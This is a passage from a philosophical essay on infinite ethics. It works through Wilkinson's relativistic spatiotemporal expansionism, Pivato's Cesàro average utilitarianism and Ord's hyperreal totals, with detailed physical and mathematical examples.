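converge unconditionally to zero or more, or grow to plus infinity in every order. To prove that nothing more complete is possible, Goodman and Lederman add three assumptions. Adding the same amounts to both outcomes must not change their ranking. A lottery must be at least as good as an outcome if all its possible results are. And two lotteries must be equally good if they give each person the same expected well-being. This last assumption already comes close to requiring utilitarianism in the finite case, so someone who cares about equality of results could reject it.

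The result does not extend to all real numbers. Suppose w gives 1 to everyone in an infinite group, while v gives 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … to the members of another. Both totals are infinite, so the Sum Order does not rank w against v, but Goodman and Lederman show that one can rank w above v without violating any of the axioms. They leave open whether a most complete ranking exists in this case.

### Choices that such rankings cannot settle

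Adam Jonsson and Martin Peterson found in 2020 that ignoring position creates a further problem when outcomes are uncertain. Goodman and Lederman describe Jonsson and Peterson's theorem as combining relative anonymity with two principles about lotteries. Roughly, the first is that a lottery should be judged by each person's expected well-being, and the second is that one lottery can be better than another only if one of its possible results is better than one of the other's.

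The conflict appears in a medical example in which an infinite population is divided into nine infinite groups, arranged in three rows and three columns. One treatment cures everyone except the people in one row, chosen at random. Another cures only the people in one column, also chosen at random. Everyone has a two-thirds chance of a cure with the first treatment and a one-third chance with the second. But whichever row and column are chosen, each treatment cures infinitely many people whom the other would not. A ranking that ignores position cannot compare any result of one treatment with any result of the other. Under such a ranking, either doubling everyone's chance of a cure is not an improvement, or a treatment can be better without any chance of a better result. The Sum Order, extended to lotteries through expected well-being, implies the second.

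Wilkinson objects that failing to rank outcomes is a serious fault even when nothing is uncertain. In his example, infinitely many people stand in a line, and an agent must let either every second person or every fifth person die. Of the first ten people, five die in the first case and two in the second, and this pattern repeats every ten people. Most people would say that the first case is worse. However, persons 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and so on die only in the first case, and persons 5, 15, 25 and so on die only in the second. Because both groups are infinite, the Counting Order does not rank the two cases.

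Wilkinson shows that the problem arises for anyone who accepts Pareto for people and allows that the same people could have occupied different places in the line. In outcome E every second person dies, and in outcome F every fifth person dies. The people can be rearranged to give a pair, E* and F*, that looks exactly like E and F, but in which E* is Pareto-better than F and F* is Pareto-worse than E. If F were at least as good as E, then F* would be at least as good as E*, since the pairs look the same. F would then be at least as good as E, which is better than F*, which is at least as good as E*, which is better than F, so F would be better than itself. A similar rearrangement rules out the opposite ranking.

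How often anyone faces such a choice depends on how far the effects of an act reach. *on infinite ethics* notes that the speed of light and the growth of entropy probably limit our causal influence to a finite part of the universe. If an act changes only finitely many lives, the Counting Order and the Sum Order can compare it with the alternatives. But the essay argues that we can't give zero probability to physics that would allow infinite effects. It also notes that, on some theories of rational choice, an agent should take into account that infinitely many similar agents elsewhere are likely to decide the same way.

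Wilkinson thinks a theory must be able to compare any two options a real agent will ever face, including options that affect infinitely many future people. Askell accepts that many infinite worlds are incomparable. Wilkinson avoids much of this incomparability by using the distances between places to compare outcomes.

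## Comparing outcomes over growing regions of spacetime

Expansionism ranks infinite outcomes by comparing their total utility within ever larger regions of spacetime. If one outcome has the higher total from some stage onward, that outcome is better.

### Counting outwards from a point

The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan published a version of the rule in 1997 for comparing two outcomes that contain the same locations. Outcome A is better than outcome B if, whichever bounded region one starts with, expanding it by the same distance in every direction eventually gives A the larger sum, and A still has the larger sum after every further expansion of this kind.

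Vallentyne and Kagan left open what the locations are. Wilkinson argues that they should be positions in spacetime. A bounded region of spacetime can contain only a finite amount of happiness, so its sum is finite. If we instead arranged people by height and began with everyone between 169 and 171 centimetres, the first sum would be infinite, because an infinite universe probably contains infinitely many people in that range.

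To state Wilkinson's version, let V_A(x) be the value at point x in outcome A, and let d(x, p) be the distance from x to a starting point p. Outcome A is better than B if, for every starting point p, there is a radius r′ such that for all r greater than r′

Σ (V_A(x) − V_B(x)) > 0, summed over all x with d(x, p) ≤ r.

The outcomes are equally good if, for every p, this sum is zero once r is large enough. The distance treats time as a fourth direction of space:

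d² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² + Δt²

with one year counting as much as one light-year.

One of Vallentyne and Kagan's examples compares happy lives at every time with happy lives at one time. Suppose that places lie one light-year apart along an endless line. In the first outcome, a happy life occurs at every place in every year from year 1 onwards. In the second, a happy life occurs at every place only in year 0. Both totals are infinite. Within a radius of 2 around place 0 in year 0, the first outcome has 4 lives and the second has 5. Within a radius of 3 the counts are 11 and 7, and within a radius of 10 they are 148 and 21. The first count grows with the area of a half-disc and the second only with its width, so the first outcome ranks higher from any starting point.

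The rule satisfies finite anonymity, since swapping finitely many values makes no difference once the region contains them all. It also satisfies the Pareto principle for places. In the case of the endless line of people, it ranks the outcome where every fifth person dies above the one where every second person dies, because as the region grows, the total for the former soon becomes higher and stays higher.

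### When the lead keeps changing

The rule can fail to compare outcomes that differ only slightly. Wilkinson imagines a family that will celebrate Christmas at the same address forever and is thinking of moving. Compared with staying, moving removes one unit of value a year at the old house and adds one at the new house. If we start counting at the old house, we reach each loss slightly before the matching gain, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0. If we start at the new house, it alternates between +1 and 0. In both cases, neither option stays ahead permanently, even if the new house is a millimetre away.

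Wilkinson therefore strengthens the rule to account for the size and length of each lead. The new rule uses the area under the graph of the running total, which is the sum of each value of the total multiplied by the range of radii over which it lasts. Outcome A is better if this area grows to plus infinity, and the outcomes are equally good if it stays within fixed bounds.

The new rule can rank two possible dates, half a year apart, for an annual holiday that will continue forever. Each holiday is worth 1, except that the first would be worth 1.01 on the later date. The running total for the later date minus that for the earlier date soon alternates between −0.99 and +0.01, so the original rule cannot rank them. But the signed area under the graph of this difference falls by about 0.49 every year, so the new rule ranks the earlier date higher.

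Wilkinson also holds that the strengthened rule calls the two addresses equally good, but the areas do not stay within bounds. If the houses are a distance D apart, a count that starts at the old house in year 0 reaches the gain in year n later than the loss by

√(n² + D²) − n ≈ D²/2n.

These delays shrink, but their sum grows like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which has no limit. The area therefore tends to minus infinity from the old house and to plus infinity from the new one, so the rule again does not rank the outcomes.

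More common choices raise the same difficulty. In another of Wilkinson's cases, a philosopher can either finish a paper that will save several lives or watch television. The choice will also affect who meets whom and which children are conceived, with further effects forever after. Wilkinson models these later differences as random, with gains and losses equally likely. The running total of the differences is then a random walk, which is certain to return to zero again and again, however many lives the paper saves, so the original rule almost never ranks such outcomes.

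The area does not solve this problem. Wilkinson says that it does, since the chance that it lies between any two fixed bounds falls to zero, but the area can still keep changing sign. After n years it is typically about n^{3/2} in size, while any fixed number of early years contribute an amount proportional to n. The early years thus matter less and less, and since gains and losses are equally likely, the area becomes hugely positive and hugely negative infinitely often, with probability 1. The strengthened rule therefore gives no verdict here either, although Wilkinson requires one on every real choice.

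### The planet Erid

So far, the rule has used a distance that combines space and time as if all observers measured them alike. Wilkinson uses the example of Erid to show the problem with this. Erid is a planet whose civilisation will last forever and produce the same amount of value every year. An agent can fly past or stop to visit. Visiting would disturb the planetary system slightly and leave it drifting forever, but nobody on Erid would be better or worse off.

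Suppose that each year on Erid is worth 1 and that the agent decides at time 0. To make the effect easy to see, let the planet drift at 80 per cent of the speed of light. For an observer at rest with the undisturbed planet, that planet's nth year ends at a distance of n from the starting point. The drifting planet's clocks run at 60 per cent of the normal rate, so its nth year ends at time 5n/3, when it has travelled 4n/3 light-years. The distance is

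n√(25 + 16)/3 ≈ 2.13n.

A ball of radius 30 therefore contains 30 years of life on the undisturbed planet but only 14 on the drifting one. The gap grows with the radius, so the visit seems to make the world worse. But an observer who moves with the drifting planet considers it at rest. This observer's ball of radius 30 contains 30 years of life on the drifting planet and 14 on the other, so the visit seems to make the world better.

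The problem also arises in Newton's theory. Both planets' clocks agree there, but motion still carries later events further from the starting point. If the drifting planet moves at a tenth of the speed of light, a ball of radius 1,000 contains 1,000 years on the undisturbed planet and 995 on the drifting one. No mechanical experiment reveals which planet is really at rest, so either could be treated as the one with more years in the ball.

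Wilkinson rejects letting each agent use distances from their own frame, for the same reason as with discounting. Wilkinson adds that if the regions also depend on the agent's acceleration, they may overlap without containing one another and may never cover all of spacetime.

Another option is to call one outcome better only if observers at all velocities agree. They disagree about Erid at every drift speed above zero, so the rule could not compare the two outcomes even if the visit made the planet drift by only a metre a century. *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism*, a conference abstract on the same problem, considers treating such outcomes as equally good instead, but points out that indifference would then not be transitive, which exposes the agent to exploitation.

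For example, suppose the agent is indifferent between the undisturbed planet and the drifting one. Giving the undisturbed planet one extra happy day does not settle the disagreement between observers, so the agent is also indifferent between the drifting planet and the undisturbed planet with the extra day. Yet the undisturbed planet is clearly better with the extra day than without it. The agent could trade the improved planet for the drifting one, trade that for the ordinary undisturbed planet, and then pay to get the extra day back, ending up where they started but with less money.

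### Regions that all observers draw alike

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius discusses two ways to define regions without choosing a reference frame. The first, which he credits to Cian Dorr, starts with two events, one of which lies in the other's causal future. The region contains every event that a signal from the earlier event could reach and from which a signal could reach the later one. It is a double light cone, which appears as a diamond in a diagram with one dimension of space. All observers agree on which events it contains, and one can enlarge it by moving the two endpoints further apart.

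They still have to agree on the endpoints. If the endpoints are 30 years before and 30 years after the decision, on a line at rest with the undisturbed planet, the region contains the events where |x| + |t| ≤ 30. For the drifting planet's nth year, |x| + |t| is 4n/3 + 5n/3 = 3n, so the region contains 30 years on the undisturbed planet and 10 on the drifting one. If the endpoints are on a line that moves with the drifting planet, the numbers swap. Wilkinson concludes that choosing the endpoints reintroduces the choice of a frame.

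The second proposal measures distance by the spacetime interval. A region then contains every event whose interval from the starting point has a size |s²| within some limit. This doesn't require choosing endpoints. The nth year on either planet lies at proper time n from the agent's decision, so each loss cancels the matching gain.

| Region | Undisturbed : drifting, if the undisturbed planet counts as at rest | Undisturbed : drifting, if the drifting planet counts as at rest |
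|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 30 | 30 : 14 | 14 : 30 |
| Double light cone, 30 years each way | 30 : 10 | 10 : 30 |
| Proper time up to 30 years | 30 : 30 | 30 : 30 |

However, these regions have infinite volume, which is also the problem with discounting by the interval. They include a strip along the edge of the light cone that never ends. With one dimension of space and a limit k on |s²|, the strip on each side has a width of about k/t at time t. It gets thinner, but its area still grows without limit, like the sum of 1/t. In three dimensions of space, the strip becomes a shell with a volume of about 4πkt at time t, which increases with t. *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism* assumed that these regions had finite volume, and Wilkinson's later paper corrects this.

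To show why infinite volume matters, Wilkinson describes an agent who can send value to the right or to the left. A radio message could do this, bringing one unit of joy to each planet in an endless row, with an identical row on the other side. The message reaches the nth planet, n light-years away, after n years. All these arrivals lie on the edge of the agent's light cone, at an interval of exactly zero from the decision. Even the smallest region around the decision therefore contains infinitely many gains and losses, so the first sum is already ∞ − ∞.

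### Starting in the agent's past

Wilkinson solves this by starting the count at an earlier event. Since the two outcomes differ only in the agent's causal future, each region needs to have a finite volume only within that future.

With one dimension of space, one can calculate that volume exactly. Put the starting point at position 0 and time 0, and the agent at position 0 and time T. Now use the coordinates u = t − x and w = t + x. The agent's causal future consists of the events for which u and w are both at least T. The squared proper time from the start to an event is t² − x² = uw, so the region out to proper time s contains the events with uw ≤ s². A small patch has area dx dt = ½ du dw, and the area is

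½ ∫ (s²/u − T) du = ½ [s² ln(s²/T²) − s² + T²]

where u runs from T to s²/T.

For T = 1 and s = 3, this gives 5.89. The region ends in two corners, 4 light-years to either side in year 5, where 5² − 4² = 3². As the starting point gets closer to the agent, the area grows to 26.1 for T = 0.1 and 67.6 for T = 0.001, and it grows without bound as T approaches zero. The area is finite because of the head start T. The surface at proper time s bends towards the edge of the starting point's light cone, while the edge of the agent's cone runs parallel to that edge but further in, so the surface meets the agent's cone at a finite distance. Wilkinson proves the same result for three dimensions of space.

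A finite volume contains a finite value if every experience of a given worth takes up some minimum amount of space and time, as a happy brain does. An endless happy life would be an exception if we assigned all its value to the moment of birth, but we can split the life into episodes. Counting only the causal future also assumes that we can compare what happens there without knowing what happens elsewhere. Pivato notes in *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* that this is a substantive condition on a ranking. Comparing sums satisfies this condition because equal contributions from elsewhere cancel.

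Wilkinson calls the resulting rule Relativistic Spatiotemporal Expansionism. Outcome A is better than B if both of these conditions hold:

- From at least one starting point, A's lead over B is finite and positive at every stage after some proper time or distance.
- From no starting point is A's lead finite and negative at every stage after some proper time or distance.

The outcomes are equally good if, for at least one starting point, the lead eventually reaches zero and stays there, and no starting point gives either outcome a lasting lead. All observers rank the outcomes the same way because they agree on every interval. In the radio case, suppose the count starts at the sender's position, T years before the message. The nth planet on either side then has a squared proper time of (n + T)² − n² = 2nT + T², so the gains and losses cancel at every stage.

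### When starting points disagree

According to Wilkinson, other starting points in the agent's past do not upset this result, because they produce a lead only over shorter and shorter stretches. One can test this with a start 5 years before the message and 3 light-years to the left of the sender. The squared proper times to the nth planet are

(n + 5)² − (n + 3)² = 4n + 16 on the right

and

(n + 5)² − (n − 3)² = 16n + 16 on the left.

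By a proper time of 20 years, the count is 96 planets on the right and 24 on the left. The right-hand row's lead of 72 keeps growing. Starting the count 3 light-years to the right gives the left-hand row the same lead. Because the two starting points give opposite rankings, neither outcome is better under Wilkinson's rule, and they are not equally good either.

Choosing a starting point reintroduces the choice of a velocity. To pass through the first start and reach the sender just as the message leaves, a traveller must move to the right at 60 per cent of the speed of light. For this traveller, the message reaches planets on the right at half the usual time intervals and those on the left at twice the usual intervals, so the count includes four times as many planets on the right as on the left. All observers agree on the count from any given start, but different starts favour different directions.

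The Erid case has the same problem. Start the count 9 years before the decision, at the position of the undisturbed planet. That planet's nth year then has a proper time of n + 9. For the drifting planet, the squared proper time is

(5n/3 + 9)² − (4n/3)² = (n + 15)² − 144.

At a large proper time s, the count includes s − 9 years on the undisturbed planet and about s − 15 on the drifting one, so the undisturbed planet has a permanent lead of about 6 years. If one starts instead 9 years back along the line of the drifting planet's motion, that planet leads by about 6. The sum does not return to zero from either start, contrary to what Wilkinson expected when judging the outcomes equally good. The rule does not compare the outcomes in either of the cases that motivated it.

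The rule does better with other infinite choices. If all the differences lie on a single worldline, as with a family that will live on one planet forever, the growing regions eventually take them in in the same order, wherever they start. The rule then ranks a future in which every fifth descendant dies young above one in which every second descendant does. It also gives the expected ranking whenever two outcomes differ in only finitely many places. For example, it ranks rescuing five people above rescuing one, from any starting point that gives finite sums.

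Wilkinson admits that the rule can violate transitivity, because a single starting point is enough to establish that two outcomes are equally good. Suppose two families live on the same straight road and will celebrate Christmas forever. The first could move from kilometre 0 to kilometre 2, and the second from kilometre 10 to kilometre 11. If only the first family moves, the gains and losses cancel when we start from kilometre 1, so under the rule this outcome is as good as both families staying. If the second family then moves too, the gains and losses from its move cancel when we start from kilometre 10.5, so both families moving is as good as only the first moving. But no single starting point makes the gains and losses from both moves cancel, so the rule cannot compare both families moving with both staying.

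To fix this, Wilkinson uses the area under the running total, as in the strengthened rule for ordinary distances. For any start, the area between A and C equals the area between A and B plus the area between B and C. So if every start with finite sums must give the same ranking, that ranking is transitive. But this rule once more fails to rank the outcomes in the example about moving house, because starts on opposite sides of the midpoint give different rankings.

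Pivato proves a related result about rules that compare two outcomes by listing the people in each in order of distance from a chosen point and then comparing the lists. If the ranking is the same for every choice of point, the rule violates weak Pareto, even on a line. The proof uses four outcomes, each with one person for every integer.

| Outcome | Position of person n | Well-being of person n |
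|---|---|---|
| A | 9n | 4n |
| B | 9n − 3 | 4n − 1 |
| C | 9n − 6 | 4n − 2 |
| D | 9n | 4n + 1 |

If we count outwards from position 1, the well-being levels are 0, 4, −4, 8, −8 in A and −1, 3, −5, 7, −9 in B, and so on. Every level in B is lower by 1, so A is better than B. For the same reason, B is better than C if we count from position −2, and C is better than D if we count from −5. By transitivity, A is better than D. But A and D have people in the same positions, and each of them is better off in D.

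This theorem doesn't apply to Wilkinson's rule, because the rule compares sums within a given distance and lets other starting points block a verdict. The proof shows why a rule needs a safeguard like this if it lets one starting point decide. Because of its safeguard, Wilkinson's rule gives no verdict about Erid.

### Curved spacetime

For curved spacetime, Wilkinson proposes measuring the distance between two events by adding up the metric along each geodesic between them and taking the lowest total. A geodesic is the equivalent of a straight line in curved spacetime, and is the path of an object in free fall. Wilkinson argues that the regions remain finite around a single star, and conjectures that they do in most realistic spacetimes, including expanding ones. He sets aside spacetimes with loops in time.

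Taking the lowest result does not work for proper time. Over all possible paths between two events, the lowest value would always be zero, because a traveller can zigzag at speeds arbitrarily close to that of light. A geodesic between two nearby events gives the longest proper time, which is why the twin who stays at home ages more than the one who travels.

Even among geodesics, the lowest value can be misleading. Consider two events at the same place, at radius 10M from a black hole of mass M, that are 100 years apart by distant clocks. A satellite that is present at both events, and completes a whole number of orbits between them, records about 83.7 years. A clock held in place by rockets records 89.4 years, and one thrown straight up at the first event so that it falls back at the second records even more. The satellite and the thrown clock are both in free fall, so the rule would use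 the satellite's time or a lower one.

The natural fix is to use the Lorentzian distance, which is the longest proper time that any traveller could record between the two events. In flat spacetime it equals the proper time along the straight path, so the earlier results don't change. It also solves the problem that some pairs of events have no geodesic between them. In de Sitter space, such pairs are too far apart for any signal to connect them, but every event in the agent's causal future is also in the causal future of the starting point.

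The Lorentzian distance is best behaved in globally hyperbolic spacetimes, where the state of the world on one suitable slice fixes all of history. In these spacetimes, the distance is finite for every pair of events and varies continuously, so the regions grow without jumps. If a traveller can get from one event to another, some free-falling traveller measures the longest possible time between them.

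With this repair, Wilkinson's conjecture holds for every spatially flat Robertson–Walker universe that expands without limit. Suppose a traveller leaves the starting point for a distant galaxy at almost the speed of light, and the agent later sends a signal to the same galaxy. The expansion of space stretches the gap between them, so the traveller arrives first and can wait there for the signal. This wait grows without limit for more and more distant galaxies, so the Lorentzian distance from the start to the signal's arrival does too. Any region with a fixed limit on that distance must therefore end after a finite time, and its volume inside the agent's causal future is finite.

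In de Sitter space, the regions are even more compact than in flat spacetime. The unit of time here is the inverse of the expansion rate, about 17 billion years. If the count starts one unit before the agent and runs to a Lorentzian distance of three, the region ends 3.11 units after the start in de Sitter space and 5 units after the start in flat spacetime.

Anti-de Sitter space, the counterpart of de Sitter space with dark energy of the opposite sign, fails the test, although Wilkinson also lists it as a promising case. Clocks at a distance r from the centre run faster than a clock at the centre by a factor of √(1 + r²/L²), where L is a fixed length. Light can travel from the centre to an arbitrarily large r in less than πL/2 by the central clock. A traveller with more than πL of central-clock time can therefore fly out far enough for their own clock to run as fast as they like, wait there,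 and return in time. The Lorentzian distance to any event more than πL after the start is therefore infinite, so the count never reaches it. Measuring along geodesics does not solve the problem, because no geodesic connects the start to many of these events. Our universe does not appear to be anti-de Sitter, but the example shows that a metric alone does not guarantee a usable distance.

*Population ethics in an infinite universe* raises a different worry about rankings that use the volume of spacetime. In general relativity, matter and energy determine volumes, so lifeless matter could affect whether a change in people's lives is an improvement. Lorentzian distance depends on matter in the same way. A dead star next to one of two equally happy civilisations slows that civilisation's clocks and changes how many of its years are counted at each stage. If a few years can change which outcome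 is ahead, the star could affect the ranking even though it makes no one's life better or worse.

Spacetime curvature doesn't resolve the conflict between starting points, because the line from each one to the agent still determines a velocity. One could allow only starting points whose line to the agent is at rest by a cosmic standard, but the comparison would then depend on how matter happens to move.

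## Averages and infinite numbers in place of a finite total

An infinite population can have a finite average. On the endless line of good and bad planets, an astronomer who counts outwards from planet c gets a total of 2c. The average over that planet and the N planets on each side is 2c/(2N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows, wherever the astronomer lives. The economist Marcus Pivato ranks infinite outcomes by averages of this kind. The philosopher Toby Ord keeps the total and allows it to be an infinite number.

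### Averaging over growing regions

For a numbered list of people with well-being u₁, u₂, u₃, …, the Cesàro average is the limit of

(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)/N

as N grows without bound. In *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, Pivato applies the same idea to people scattered through spacetime. One chooses a centre, averages over everyone whose life lies within a distance r of it, and lets r grow. If N(r) is the set of these people and |N(r)| is their number, the average is the limit of

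(1/|N(r)|) Σ uₙ, summed over everyone in N(r).

Comparing averages ranks many outcomes that the Counting Order leaves unranked. If every fifth person in an endless line dies, the share who survive is 0.8, compared with 0.5 if every second person dies.

Pivato imposes three conditions on the population. Mortality requires every life to fit inside some region of finite radius, which excludes people who live forever. Local finiteness requires each such region to contain only finitely many people. Subexponential growth requires that for any fixed distance R,

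|N(r + R)| / |N(r)| → 1 as r → ∞.

If well-being has an upper and a lower bound, the growth condition makes the choice of centre irrelevant to the average. Suppose two centres are a distance R apart, and draw a sphere of radius r around each. Everyone within r − R of the first centre is within r of the second, and everyone within r of the second is within r + R of the first. The populations of the two spheres can therefore differ only in people who live between r − R and r + R from the first centre. Under the growth condition, this shell's share of the population shrinks to zero as r grows. Because well-being is bounded, the shell's effect on the average does too.

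For example, suppose people are spread evenly through flat four-dimensional spacetime, so that |N(r)| grows like r⁴, and R is 10. At r = 1,000 the shell contains about 8 per cent as many people as the region, and at r = 100,000 about 0.08 per cent. If the population instead doubled with every 10 units of distance, three quarters of the people within r + 10 would always live in the shell, and the averages from the two centres could differ however large r became.

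The condition also excludes some populations that grow more slowly than exponentially. Pivato treats it as met whenever |N(r)| stays between two fixed multiples of some power of r, but there are exceptions. Suppose one person lives at the centre and everyone else lives in thin shells at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each with as many people as live inside it. Then |N(r)| stays between r and 2r, but the condition fails because |N(r)| doubles at every shell.

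### Averaging over reference frames

Observers in relative motion disagree about which lives lie within a distance r. In *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime*, Pivato therefore lets the set of reference frames grow with the region. The set N(r) contains each person whose whole life fits within r of the centre in at least one frame within r of a chosen central frame. Each frame is eventually included as r grows.

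This requires a distance between frames. Pivato uses the square root of the kinetic energy that one unit of mass at rest in one frame has in the other. In units where the speed of light is 1, this is

δ = √(γ − 1), with γ = 1/√(1 − w²),

where w is the relative speed. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 1.25 and δ is 0.5. A change of central frame then works like a change of centre: it adds or removes only people in a shell, and the growth condition makes their share vanish.

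The proof assumes that a direct route between two frames is never longer than a detour, and this δ violates that assumption. If two ships leave a station in opposite directions at 60 per cent of the speed of light, δ between each ship's frame and the station's frame is 0.5, so the detour through the station's frame has length 1. The ships move at about 88 per cent of the speed of light relative to each other, so δ between their frames is 1.06. Measuring the distance with rapidity, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of w, repairs the proof because rapidities along one line add up.

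The choice of event is harder to remove. All the frames in Pivato's collection share the same event as their origin. For an observer who moves at nearly the speed of light, very remote events can be close to that origin if they lie near the edge of its light cone. Because space has three dimensions, a great many people live in that remote region, and for large r they outnumber everyone else in N(r).

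Suppose people fill infinite space evenly from year 0 onwards and each live 80 years. Earth emits a flash of light in year 0. People who live within 1,000 years of the flash reaching their location have well-being 1, and everyone else has 0. In any single frame, the happy people are a vanishing share of the population, so the average is 0. With Pivato's growing set of frames, the average is close to 1 if the shared origin is Earth in year 0, and close to 0 if it is Earth in year 10,000. A change of origin is equivalent to a change of centre only within a single frame, but Pivato treats the two as equivalent here too.

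The average can depend on the choice of origin, centre or frame only if happiness varies systematically on the largest scales. If happiness is distributed in the same way everywhere, apart from random local variation, the average is the same for every choice.

### Averages that never settle

Some populations have no long-run average. In an example of Pivato's, the list starts with a single 0. Next come one +1 and one −1, then two of each, then four of each, and so on, and in every round all the gains come before the losses. The first 3, 7, 15 or 31 values add up to zero. But the first 5 add up to 2, the first 11 to 4 and the first 23 to 8, so the average keeps returning to slightly more than ⅓ and then falling back to 0.

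Pivato excludes such cases by considering only outcomes in which the share of people with any reasonably simple property approaches a limit. Nakamura's *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) extends the ranking to all bounded lists. The extended ranking must agree with the average wherever one exists. It must also rank one list at least as high as another if the first list's running total is at least as high from some point on. These requirements put the value of Pivato's example between 0 and ⅓, but they don't determine the exact value.

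### The axioms behind the average

Pivato (2020), in *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility*, established when a ranking of infinite lists amounts to a ranking by long-run averages. The version for spacetime first lists people in order of their distance from the centre. Its main axioms are, roughly:

- If a positive share of people exchange one kind of life for a better one, and nothing else changes, the outcome is better.
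- If outcomes that come arbitrarily close to A, for everyone at once, are all at least as good as B, then so is A.
- People whose lives are the same in both outcomes do not affect the comparison.
- Rearranging lives makes no difference if the share of the first N people who move beyond place N tends to zero.

The axiom about rearrangements allows moving everyone by up to a thousand places, but not the rearrangement that turned well-being for every fourth person into well-being for every second person, because that doubles the average. The axioms also don't specify how to score a life, so a prioritarian could average the square roots of well-being.

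Nakamura derives the average for a sequence of generations from different axioms. Uniform Pareto requires an outcome to be better if every generation gains at least some fixed amount. Incremental equity requires an extra amount of well-being to be equally good whichever generation receives it. The third axiom is continuity, as in Pivato's list. The last, mean consistency, concerns a planner who can foresee only the first T generations and assumes that all later ones will have the average well-being of those T. If one outcome looks at least as good as another on this assumption for every sufficiently large T, it must be at least as good.

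Nakamura also notes that if a list has a long-run average, its discounted sum, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, approaches that average as the discount rate falls to zero.

### Why a rescue does not change the average

Suppose that everyone in an infinite population has a life worth 50, except for one child whose life will be worth only 10 unless an agent steps in. Rescuing the child would not change the long-run average, and neither would a billion such rescues, so ranking by averages does not avoid Bostrom's infinitarian paralysis.

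Even some infinite effects leave the average unchanged. If inhabited planets fill flat spacetime evenly, the population within a distance r grows like r⁴ in any one frame, while the population of a single planet that lasts forever grows only like r. The planet's share of the total therefore shrinks toward zero as r grows, so the average would be the same whether Earth were a paradise or a hell for all time.

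This insensitivity follows from principles that each look harmless. Suppose that in a second world there is no rescue, but everyone has an extra 0.01. Taking 0.005 from each of 8,000 other people and giving the resulting 40 units to the child makes this world neither better nor worse, by incremental equity. After the transfer, everyone is at least 0.005 better off than in the world with the rescue, so the second world is better by uniform Pareto. The same argument works for any smaller positive extra. By continuity, a world with neither the rescue nor the extra is then at least as good as the world with the rescue.

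Anyone who thinks that the rescue matters must therefore reject one of the three principles, and continuity is the easiest to give up. The Sum Order violates continuity because it ranks a gain of 0.01 for each of infinitely many people above one rescue, and does the same for any smaller positive amount, but still ranks the rescue above no benefit to anyone.

Defenders of the average can answer that the obvious alternatives have a similar defect. Pivato's theorem about the four outcomes A to D shows that any transitive ranking that lists people by distance and treats all centres alike violates weak Pareto, so it cannot count every benefit to a single person as an improvement. But the theorem does not cover the Sum Order, because the Sum Order compares each person's well-being in one outcome with the same person's in the other. Pivato doubts that "the same person" means anything across very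 different worlds, but this doubt hardly applies to the child, who already exists when the agent decides.

### Totals that are infinite numbers

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord traces the paralysis to the number system. Ordinary calculus has a single positive infinity, so ∞ + 1 = ∞. The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers with infinite numbers of many sizes and infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

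One can construct infinite numbers from running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the running totals 1, 2, 3, …, and this sequence represents a number called ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the running totals 2, 4, 6, …, which are twice as large at every stage, so its value is 2ω. Addition, multiplication and comparison work stage by stage.

| Sum | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
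| 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + … | 1, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … | 1, 3, 6, 10, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 |
| 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + … (a 1 at each square number) | 1, 1, 1, 2, … | √ω, rounded down |

If one term of a sum rises by 7, so does every running total from that stage on, and the sum's value therefore rises by exactly 7. A reader of the forum post on *Evaluating the Infinite* suspected that removing one person's well-being would still leave ω. Ord replied with the third sum in the table. From the second stage on, its running total is one less than the stage number, so its value is ω − 1.

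Infinite numbers also make it possible to rank richer infinite futures above poorer ones. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation with a finite supply of energy could have infinitely many years of experience by hibernating for exponentially longer periods. Ord estimates that such a future would be worth on the order of log ω, which is infinitely less than constant flourishing. Probabilities also matter again, because a 1 per cent chance of ω is worth 0.01ω, whereas if there were only one infinite value, that chance would be worth as much as a certainty of ω.

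### Dependence on the ultrafilter

Two sequences represent the same hyperreal number as long as they agree at a decisive set of stages, even if they differ at others. A free ultrafilter determines which sets are decisive, as in Lauwers's complete ranking. Whether the odd-numbered stages are decisive, for example, depends on the ultrafilter.

The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has the running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. Its value is (ω + 1)/2 if the ultrafilter makes the odd stages decisive and −ω/2 if it makes the even stages decisive. The same world is therefore infinitely good under some ultrafilters and infinitely bad under others.

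One could call such sums undefined, or pick one ultrafilter arbitrarily. Ord prefers to accept only statements that hold for every ultrafilter. The sum is then infinite, and adding 7 to one term raises it by 7, but whether it is positive remains undetermined. Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters. If half of them count the odd stages and half the even ones, the average of the two values is ¼, which several established methods also assign to this series. But Ord has not found a satisfactory definition of such an average.

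If we accept only rankings that hold for every ultrafilter, one list ranks above another exactly when its running total moves ahead at some point and stays ahead. Economists call this the overtaking criterion, and expansionism applies the same idea to regions of spacetime. In this case the hyperreals add no new rankings of outcomes, but they provide differences, ratios and expected values.

Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, welcomes the approach but worries about its dependence on order. A reader of that post compares 1 − 1 + 2 − 2 + … with −1 + 1 − 2 + 2 − …. If the odd stages are decisive, the first sum is (ω + 1)/2 and the second is −(ω + 1)/2. If the even stages are decisive, both are zero. Adding a single zero to the front of each sum moves every running total one stage later, so with the same ultrafilter an infinite difference disappears, or a tie becomes an infinite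 difference. Adding a neutral year to the start of history, identical in both outcomes, would therefore change whether one outcome is infinitely better than the other.

### Shape, origin and motion

To apply the method to space, Ord lets a region grow outwards and represents the total value inside it by a hyperreal number. Suppose value has the same density ρ everywhere. A cube that reaches a distance r from its centre to each face has volume 8r³, so the total is 8ρω³. A sphere of radius r gives (4/3)πρω³, or about 4.19ρω³. The total for the same universe is therefore almost twice as large with a cube as with a sphere.

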